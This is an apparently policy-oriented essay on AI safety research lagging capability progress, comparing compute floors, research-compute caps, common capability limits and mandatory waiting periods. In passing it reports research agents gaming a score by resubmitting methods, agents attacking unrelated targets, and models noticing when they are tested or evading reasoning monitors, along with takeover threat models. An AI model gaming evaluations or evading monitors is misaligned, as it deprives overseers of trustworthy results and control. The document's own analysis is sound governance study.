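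The last problem matters most when people combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is safe, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but about one in ten if they all rely on one theory that has a 10% chance of being false. A company that mistakenly treated the errors as independent would be far too confident that the model is safe.

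Chen and colleagues' agents show how easily research can converge. Of the methods they proposed against flattery, 98% used the same basic approach. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The monitors caught these cases, but the agents weren't trying very hard to hide them.

A mistake in capability research usually shows up when the new model performs badly, but a mistake in safety research may show up only after a company has put the model to use. Until then, the company would overestimate $S$, and nothing would prompt anyone to correct the mistake.

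In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI speeding up the research. He thinks very low risk would require many years of slowdown. Whether he or Amodei is right probably depends on how much of the remaining work has a score that an agent can improve. Chen and colleagues' results are a good reason to expect fast progress on that kind of work, but they provide little evidence about the rest.

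### Institutions and adoption

Some of what makes AI safe happens outside research, in laws, audits and public decisions. These may not keep up when technology speeds up, a problem MacAskill and Moorhouse call "asymmetric acceleration". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they imagine the technological changes of the last hundred years happening in ten. Because people wouldn't think ten times as fast and many institutions have fixed schedules, it would be like living through the century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

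In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Small, expert institutions can be slow too. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. In eleven weeks, capability rises by about 55% if it doubles every four months, and more than doubles if it doubles every two months. AI can help assessors read documents, but it can't do much to shorten an election or a court case.

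Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect society to have more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI changes the world when people adopt useful products, not when a laboratory invents a better method. Invention, product development and adoption each have their own speed limits, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. On this view, how much safety work is needed depends mainly on the capability that people use for important tasks, which may be far below that of the best model in a laboratory.

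Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but Narayanan points out that they ship products only moderately faster and that the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work that nobody can specify as a task. This would limit the speed of progress, and he thinks it is good because it keeps people in control.

Other evidence suggests that slow adoption protects against only some risks. Hospitals and courts may take years to change, but AI companies adopt their own models almost immediately, and Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. The OpenAI agents that attacked unrelated targets didn't need the public to adopt them first. METR also found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is a larger effect than the software example would suggest.

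Narayanan allows for this exception. In his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defended the framework, except where something like recursive self-improvement interrupts the usual pattern. In September he wrote that people could lose control if AI builds its own successors in a closed loop, and that regulating this loop would be better than limiting compute. He and Amodei disagree less on this point than their general outlooks suggest.

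### A boom or a barrier

Under George's test, if a boom in one branch causes the imbalance, the other branches keep growing too. Safety work is growing quickly, which suggests that the cause is a boom in capabilities. The timing also supports this, because capability progress sped up sharply in 2026, while most of the obstacles to safety work are much older.

But George expected a boom to correct itself because other producers were free to respond. An obstacle that predates the boom can keep safety work from responding fully, even if it doesn't make that work shrink. The boom may therefore explain why the shortfall grew, and such obstacles may explain why it lasts. There are at least four possible obstacles.

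A developer pays for its safety work but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a company could spend $100 million to halve an expected loss of $1 billion, of which it would bear only a tenth. The company would save only $50 million, so it would lose money, even though everyone together would gain $400 million. Rivals also benefit, since they can adopt any safety method the company publishes. Amodei regards this as an advantage because Anthropic wants the whole industry to be safer, but most companies would see it as giving away their research.

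The pattern of existing work fits this explanation. Learning from human feedback, which improves products, has attracted far more research than methods for controlling a model that works against its developers, which are less useful to ordinary customers. The barrier is not absolute, because companies also pay for a lot of interpretability research that currently earns them little.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race between teams developing AI. Each team has an ability $c$ and chooses a level of caution $s$ between 0 and 1. Caution takes time, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between them.

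Take two teams that know each other's ability, and let the leader be ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses caution $s$, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than $s - \Delta$. That is worth about $s - \Delta$ to it, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. It will therefore cut corners to win whenever $s$ is greater than $\Delta/e$, so the most caution the leader can afford is

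$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity ($e = 1$), the leader chooses caution of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60%. With enmity still at 0.5 and a lead of 0.5, the leader can be fully cautious. Close races between bitter rivals are the most dangerous, and leads at the AI frontier have become short.

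Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's abilities. This is an argument against having companies publish their progress, though companies would also need such information to trust an agreement to slow down. The model probably overstates the danger of ordinary products, because it has one race with one winner, and real companies can lose customers by releasing something unsafe. It fits better if the first company to automate AI research could gain a lead nobody else could close.

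The dependence scores suggest that outsiders don't need frontier models for most safety research. If they did, restricted access would be a severe barrier. But the scores probably understate how much restricted access hinders research, because the data don't include papers that nobody could write for lack of access.

Access seems to matter most at the last step, testing a method on a production system. Outsiders can develop methods on small open models, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. But a promising method from Anthropic's earlier trial made no significant difference in the company's production system, and only Anthropic could run that test. Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose how they build and supervise their models. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission about Anthropic's safety reports that "we are still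 the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Competition makes this barrier worse. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, which may keep rivals from speeding up but also denies outsiders the evidence about acceleration they most need.

There is little evidence of a shortage of safety researchers. Chen and colleagues say that human researchers' time still limits progress on alignment failures, and they compare the $150 an hour they pay people with about $4 an hour for an agent. The price difference shows that automation could be very useful, but it doesn't measure how many qualified people are looking for work or how many positions are unfilled.

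Automation may change which skill is scarce. Anthropic suggests that evaluating research could replace coming up with ideas as the main constraint. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees. If they proposed 150 methods and a researcher spent half an hour reading each one, the reading would take 75 hours and cost $11,250. Reading only the most successful methods would cost less, but those would include any that succeeded by exploiting a flaw in the test.

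## Giving safety work more resources

George's cure for a shortage was to remove whatever held production back. That would partly work for safety research, since outside researchers could do more if companies gave them better access to models. But no price rises when safety work runs short, so even with every obstacle gone, somebody would still have to decide to pay for more.

### Choosing what comes first

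In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general rule for such decisions, *differential technological development*, which is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a profitable technology, and thought the order of arrival was easier to change. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and others, names three kinds of technology worth speeding up: safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less harmful; defensive technologies, which limit the damage it does; and substitutes, which give the same benefits at less risk. For AI, a safety technology might be training that makes a model more honest, a defensive technology might be software that repairs security holes, and a substitute might be a narrow medical model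 that replaces a general one.

Suppose a tool for attacking computers will arrive in month 12 and a good defense in month 20, leaving people exposed for eight months. Either speeding up the defense or delaying the attack tool by eight months would remove the exposure. But if the tool is also useful for honest work, everyone would go without that use during the delay. George preferred to increase the supply of the scarce good for this reason, which applies here with little change.

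George would have liked the rest of the idea less, because he trusted supply and demand to set the proportions. Differential development requires someone to choose which technologies to favor, often before anyone knows how people will use them. It also allows for holding back dangerous technologies, and George rejected holding back production as a cure for gluts.

Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who objected in 1955 that helpful and dangerous techniques were too entangled for anyone "to separate the lions from the lambs." In computer security, for example, defenders and attackers need the same list of security holes. According to Casper and Mindermann, new AI models abruptly raised the number of holes found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. But a company can favor defense by giving such a model to the people who maintain critical software some months before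 it sells the model to everyone. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also made society's resilience to failures and misuse a separate area of research, because prevention alone was not stopping enough incidents. Its priorities include faster patching and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

Inside an AI company, the choice is largely about how to allocate chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats moving compute between capability and safety research as a numerical form of differential development. Anthropic has described its compute as a single pool that it can use for either kind of research or for customers, so in principle it could change the split quickly.

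### Spending floors

The simplest way to favor safety work is a floor, a minimum share of some resource that a company must devote to it. Gan notes that such commitments predate the current debate about pacing. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in the journal *Science* for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

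In May 2024, less than a year after OpenAI announced its pledge, both leaders of the team it was meant for, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, reported that the team never received close to the promised 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

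The pledge was weakly worded. Even if OpenAI had kept it, safety's share of the company's compute could have shrunk every year, because a fifth of the compute secured *to date* is a fixed amount that doesn't grow with the total. If OpenAI had secured 100 units when it made the pledge, it would have set aside 20. If its total compute then tripled every year, it would have 2,700 units after three years, and the 20 would be about 0.7% of them.

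No published figure since then appears close to a third. In one week of July 2026, 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety, less than a fifth of the share Bengio and Hinton wanted. The comparison is rough because they were talking about budgets and included ethical use, while Anthropic counted compute and left out work that helps both safety and capabilities. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing, but it has not said by how much.

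In the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) bases the 25% floor on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. The floor would apply once a model reached 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and would rise with further progress. A floor that rises with capability fits the earlier formula better than a fixed one, at least if $a$ is above 1. But the trigger seems very late. The writer rates GPT-6 Astra at 169 and assumes, as a simplification, that the danger doubles every 5 points. On that assumption, AI would become about 150 times as dangerous before the floor applied. The writer concedes that the proposal is too weak, but defends it as a precedent that companies might accept.

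A bigger problem is that a floor gives companies a reason to relabel their work. The invented company from earlier uses 6 units of research compute for safety alone, 14 for work that helps both sides, and 80 for capability alone. If a law required it to use 20% of its research compute for safety, it could count the shared work as safety and comply without changing how it uses any of that compute. To prevent this, the regulator would need to know the real purpose of each project, which the company will always know more about.

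The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes requiring companies either to spend perhaps 25% of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results, or to donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. The publication rule would discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety research, because a company that did so would bear the whole cost and give its competitors the benefits. The auditor could mostly check whether the work had been published, and would seldom have to judge its purpose.

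Publication could also make the research less relevant. Companies won't want to use their best models and methods in experiments that rivals will read, so researchers might end up studying something less like the systems that matter. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve exceptions. It would start the floor at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability, and raise it only after seeing what the research produced. In its projections, 70% of compute goes to customers, 25% to published safety research and 5% to capability. It assumes the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute devoted to capability, so the effective input to capability progress would be twice the official share even if the rule worked roughly as intended.

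### Reallocating compute

A cap on capability research avoids the need to decide whether each remaining project is good safety work. In November 2026 Dean and Larsen published a plan of this kind. Companies would first disclose how they use their compute, and then move a large part of it away from capability research. Their illustration looks like this:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
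| Capability research, including customer traffic used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The plan cuts capability research's share by 46 percentage points, of which 32 go to customers and only 7 to other research. Giving more to customers than to safety researchers is probably sensible, because the company earns money from customers and will resist the plan less.

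The disclosure works in four steps. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, the kind of chip, how long it ran, and the code and data it used. It then converts usage on different chips to a common unit, and AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capability and other work. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability work. Finally, an outside auditor checks the figures. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where they can be punished for false reports, ideally with the same liability as for financial statements.

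Capability research, in their scheme, includes experiments to improve methods or data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes. Such work counts even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a similar definition and explain why it should err toward including too much. A restriction has to slow AI progress even when companies adjust their work to avoid the label, so wrongly counting harmless work is a smaller mistake than missing work that speeds up progress. Counting everything an AI company does would be the most robust rule, but they exempt some safety and product work because they want companies to use the remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information.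 If the exemptions prove too hard to judge, they would drop some of them.

This strictness could shrink some of the most useful safety work, even though the policy is meant to help it. In the example with 6, 14 and 80 units, the 14 units of shared work, such as better ways to train a model's values, would fall under the cap and compete with pure capability research for what was left.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their audit is too weak for a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that further measures could keep the error at about 6%. If that means six points of total compute, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%. If capability progress varies with the square root of the compute behind it, as Gan assumes, cutting the share from 66% to 20% would slow progress to 55% of its former speed. A true share of 26% would slow it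 to 63%, so the policy would still work, but less well.

A rough estimate from the same assumptions suggests that the plan, although it gives safety more resources, would work mainly by slowing capability progress. Gan supposes that half of safety learning continues without any dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from 4% to 11% would then speed up safety learning by about a third. Safety learning per unit of capability progress would rise about 2.4-fold, with roughly two thirds of that gain (on a log scale) coming from slower capability progress.

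One reason to limit research compute, and not just large training runs, is that companies could save up methods during a limit on pretraining and then make a sudden jump in capability. Anthropic saw this problem, and Lifland (2026) raises it in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adding that somebody could steal the saved methods. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* likewise favors a hard cap on companies' internal research compute over token taxes, bans on data centers, or six-month pauses in training. Lifland adds that almost any other rule also needs audited figures on compute, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips. This seems right, and it makes disclosure worth having even for people who reject the cap.

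Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A crude check gives a similar number. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year and it cuts the share it uses for capabilities from 66% to 15%, it needs about 13 months to get back to its previous amount of capability compute. Dean and Larsen don't think a year is likely to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They are also not very confident in any particular detail of the plan. The AI Futures Project adds that any constant share provides most of the extra time early, while models are still relatively weak, although that time would be more valuable later.

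### Who should give up the compute

Dean and Larsen take compute from capability research and give most of it to customers. Gan asks whether safety research should instead get its compute from customers. Compute from either source can support the same safety research, but the side effects differ. Taking chips from capability research slows it down, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each dangerous step but also keeps the world at each level of danger for longer. It also means the company takes longer to finish its most capable model and hand over the chips that capability research no longer needs.

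The answer depends on how many of those chips customers could use. In Gan's baseline, customers are the better source if they would end up with more than 63.5% of all compute, and otherwise capability research should contribute too. The starting split also matters, because a company that already spends most of its compute on capability research loses little time by giving some up. In the model, capability research becomes the better source once its share passes about 64%. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This supports Dean and Larsen's choice, although some of that 73% must be going to things other than capability research.

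In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% if customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, mostly early on. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fits the productivity of safety research to another judgment in the same example, so neither percentage is a forecast. The advice to move compute to safety research early is more robust, because knowledge gained at the start protects people from then on, and customers lose least from giving up compute while models are still weak.

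### What safety work lacks

All these plans assume that safety researchers could make good use of more compute. Leike's complaint suggests that his team could have used more in 2024. But much safety research is cheap. Anthropic's nine automated researchers beat their human colleagues at a well-defined problem for about $18,000. Compute seems scarcest for work on the largest models.

Whether extra compute would help safety research more than a pause depends on how much it speeds up learning. Under Gan's assumptions, quadrupling safety's share of compute from 5% to 20% for 18 months would make learning one and a half times as fast, so researchers would gain the equivalent of nine extra months. A 12-month pause at the start would give them 12 extra months, all before the dangerous period began. But if learning grew in proportion to compute, the larger share would be worth 54 extra months. Nobody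 has measured which assumption is closer to the truth. Companies could start by giving similar safety teams very different amounts of compute and comparing what they produce.

Funding for safety work is less secure than AI's recent growth might suggest. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major safety funders have much of their wealth tied up in AI, in addition to the money that comes from AI companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation. The AI boom gives safety researchers richer donors, rather than the additional buyers that a boom gives other producers in George's coal example. Those donors could become poorer if AI companies lost most of their value. One commenter on Chen's questions thought the lost funding might matter much less in that case, presumably because capability progress would slow too.

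More money doesn't immediately produce more experienced researchers, and we still don't have a good count of how many more safety work needs. A floor on compute for safety could quadruple that compute within a month, but the same people would have to decide how to use it.

Extra resources may add labor more easily than new ideas. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* contrasts two imagined futures. In the first, AI makes capability research ten times as fast in 2030, but alignment research speeds up only in 2032 because it depends on new concepts and gives researchers few clear signals of success. By then, capability research has made progress that would have taken twenty years at the old pace. In the second, AI solves major safety problems in 2030, while capability research still depends on enormous amounts of compute. Moving compute to safety would work very well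 in the second future, because it would slow capability research and support safety research that could use the compute. In the first, it would help safety research much less, though a cap on compute might still slow capability research.

Some of the shortfall comes from companies not using known methods, which Casper and Mindermann want to address with stronger incentives and accountability. A floor on safety *research* doesn't address this problem. Dean and Larsen's illustration helps a little, because it nearly triples the compute for classifiers that catch misuse in daily operation.

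The last scarce input is time. Amodei wants capability progress to slow because he no longer thinks investing in risk prevention is enough, and this is hard to dispute for at least some kinds of safety work. An AI company with enough chips can watch a thousand agents at once for ten days, but it can't find out on the first day what they will do on the tenth. If they do something alarming, researchers have to find a fix, train a new model, and watch for another ten days.

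## Making capability progress wait for safety

The other remedy is to produce less of whatever is in excess, which George rejected because it leaves everyone poorer. Slowing AI has a similar drawback, because people would wait longer for the benefits of better models. But most of the proposals would slow capability growth without taking away models people already use. Too much capability could do far more damage than a glut of coal, so the delay may be worth accepting.

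### A threshold, a milestone and a stop

The proposals closest to George's idea of proportion would forbid developers to pass a set capability threshold until someone has reached a specified safety milestone. If safety researchers reach the milestone before developers reach the threshold, developers never have to stop. A coal syndicate, by contrast, limits the supply of coal no matter how much people need it.

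In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capability when necessary. (He works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.) A rule that makes capability progress wait for safety needs all three. Without restraint, the pause in capability development never happens. Without good evaluation, it ends too early or too late, and without safety progress, it never ends.

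AI companies began to adopt such rules in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined safety levels, loosely modeled on those of biology laboratories. Each level paired dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required, and Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. The safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic didn't have to pause.

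In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its promise to stop even if other developers did not, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race would predict the change, since a leader in that model can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

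Models then started to reach the thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, reports preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* reports that Anthropic said in the autumn that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. Crossing a threshold shows only that capability has risen, and whether safety has fallen short depends on which safeguards exist by then.

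### Common limits

Pachocki's proposal of 22 November would replace each company's private thresholds with shared ones. Developers would commit not to pass a certain level, measured by loss and other metrics, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He wants an industry standard to define the first limit and what developers must achieve before passing it, with more limits to follow.

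He didn't say where the first limit should be, but he explained why the range of 0.68–0.70 worries him. OpenAI expects new capabilities, written reasoning that is less useful for monitoring, and models that are better at noticing when they are being tested. More safety work would therefore be required just as some existing safety work lost its value.

Suppose developers set the limit at 0.70, which OpenAI would reach in about five months at its recent pace. If a new kind of monitor took 12 months to develop, the stop would last about seven months. If it took four months, there would be no stop. At OpenAI's much slower pace before February, the monitor would probably be ready before the limit was reached, so the limit would never take effect. The length of the stop depends on how fast capabilities and safety research each advance, which is appropriate if the aim is to keep them in proportion.

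Within hours, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so an uncorrected limit would stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that the correction was easy. Manheim answered that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair. The correction does look easy, but agreeing on a measure is politically harder because the choice also determines which company has to stop first.

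In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman shared the worries about later training and about methods that pile up during a stop. He added that a developer could worsen its loss on purpose while barely hurting the skills it cares about, and that American companies would probably end the stop at once if China stole the saved methods. He also said that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and he doubted that anyone would find out soon. He preferred to cap the compute that companies use for research.

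His last point is the most serious because it applies to any milestone, not just limits based on loss. Pachocki's example partly addresses it, since a monitor is easier to test than safety as a whole. Researchers can train models to misbehave in known ways and count how often the monitor detects it. But the monitor could still miss a kind of misbehavior that nobody thought to train in, so developers could reach the milestone while safety still falls short elsewhere. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, said he was eager to work on shared measures, though he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

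### From a statement to a waiting period

Common limits were raised late in a debate that had begun in the summer. In June Anthropic published a report on AI systems that build better AI systems. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the report as a warning about a breakthrough perhaps two years away.

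In July employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures. It warned that automated research might speed up capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that society might need "the option to buy time". No company or country wanted to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone at once. The statement therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

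Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed, along with the chief scientist of Meta's AI division and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. People who direct capability research were asking for a way to limit it. But the statement committed them to nothing, and they didn't all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes another signatory, Dean W. Ball, as saying that most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's".

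A slowdown of Ball's kind could help a great deal and still leave safety work under more pressure than it is now. Suppose capability doubles every four months today, and would double every month if companies automated their research without restraint, but only every two months with pacing. If $a = 1$, safety work has to grow eightfold a year to keep up today, and would have to grow 64-fold with pacing and about 4,100-fold with unrestrained automation.

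In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as anyone could verify them. Anthropic committed to the first step. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, recalls that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the plan within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, did not endorse it.

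On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law on frontier companies:

- They would assess the risks every time they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training as well as release.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
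- The law would block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last principle is a conditional rule like Pachocki's, but legally binding. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

Anthropic also took several steps on its own. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security falls short, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until the classifiers that catch misuse improve.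 *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes this pause as an effort to let safety and security keep up.

### How much time a wait buys

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will lead to an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, and that nobody makes any progress during the waits. The waits then delay that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers even this optimistic, and compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

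By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. But Anthropic has not adopted the longer wait unilaterally. Häggström objects that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do.

A wait slows progress by an amount that depends on how fast the models come. If each generation normally takes $T$ days and the wait adds $W$ more, progress falls to

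$$\frac{T}{T+W}$$

of its former speed.

| Days per generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 90% | 67% | 57% |
| 60 | 81% | 50% | 40% |
| 30 | 68% | 33% | 25% |

A fixed wait therefore restrains progress more as progress speeds up, and nobody has to measure capability precisely. The AI Futures Project saw the same advantage in a stricter rule it suggested in August, which would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could support the rule, since it would do little harm if they were right. The public might also get each model before the company's own researchers did, which would give society more warning.

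These percentages exaggerate the effect, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. Lifland reports much smaller delays from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. If every improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. All of these delays are medians of very wide ranges.

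In the model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by even less, two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers will keep finding better methods while they wait, and the January run can use them. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims can be true. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, so Anthropic may give up a lot of its position without delaying dangerous AI much, which is the usual problem when a single company holds back.

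The delay did more to advance safety than to slow capabilities. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, some of them senior. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Experienced people are harder to add than chips, so moving them may matter more than the six-week delay itself.

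### The clock or the evidence

How long should a wait be? Suppose safety researchers need $D$ days to deal with each new model, and the next one would normally arrive after $T$ days. The wait that keeps them from falling behind is

$$W = \max(0,\ D - T).$$

If models arrive every 60 days and each takes 100 days of safety work, adding a 40-day wait per model gives researchers just enough time. With a 14-day wait, they fall another 26 days behind with each model, and are 156 days behind after six models. With a 60-day wait, they finish each model's safety work 20 days early, so users wait 20 days longer than necessary. But if each model takes 150 days of safety work, even a 60-day wait is too short. A fixed wait doesn't change with the amount of safety work, so it is the right length only by chance.

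Some safety work does take a fixed amount of time, though. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a set number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear, such as those of agents that work together or for a long time. The company could keep training the model in the meantime, because blocking that too would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would pile up.

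A rule that ends when the safety work is done avoids guessing $D$, but someone has to judge when the work is done. The usual proposal is a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that a model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company has to halt until it resolves their objections.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) thinks this would fail in practice. Nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to approve. Companies might carry on as before, but with official approval. In this report's terms, if auditors believe coverage is 100% when it is really 50%, a conditional rule lets the next model through when it should hold it back, while a fixed wait still applies.

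Westover also argues that even a perfect test of whether using a model would directly cause harm wouldn't be enough. A company could still come close to building a dangerous model and have its methods stolen. A promise to stop later is also less believable than stopping now, and a late stop would leave other countries little time to respond. As a stopgap, he favors blunt rules, such as banning the use of models less than six months old for AI research, or capping research compute at 10% of its level at the end of 2026.

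His criticism of present evidence is convincing, but blunt rules also need a condition for ending them. He wants countries to try to ban further development until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, which is itself a milestone, and a much stricter one than a better monitor.

The AI Futures Project, which published Westover's essay, still regards a limit on risk as the ideal in the long run. In August it gave the example of barring any company from running more than a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe. If three companies each ran exactly that risk, the combined chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months. For comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. The project calls its own limit enormously high, but doubts that companies could easily meet even that.

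The rules respond to quite different things:

| Rule | What ends the restriction | What the rule responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A date | Time |
| Amodei's 60–90 days | A date, unless an agency extends it | Time, and whatever the agency considers |
| Cap on research compute | A change in the law | Neither capability nor safety |
| Common limit | A stated milestone | Capability, and one kind of safety work |
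| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | The shortfall, as the company judges it |
| Monthly limit on risk | A lower estimate from assessors | Remaining risk |

The rules lower in the table come closer to what we care about but are harder to check. Outsiders can easily verify that 14 days have passed but can hardly verify that Anthropic is right to be satisfied. For now, the best rule probably combines a minimum wait, which applies even if everyone thinks the model is safe, with a condition that can only make the wait longer. Amodei's proposed law comes close to this. Much would depend on whether the agency was required, or merely allowed, to extend the wait when safety work fell short.

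### A pause, and China

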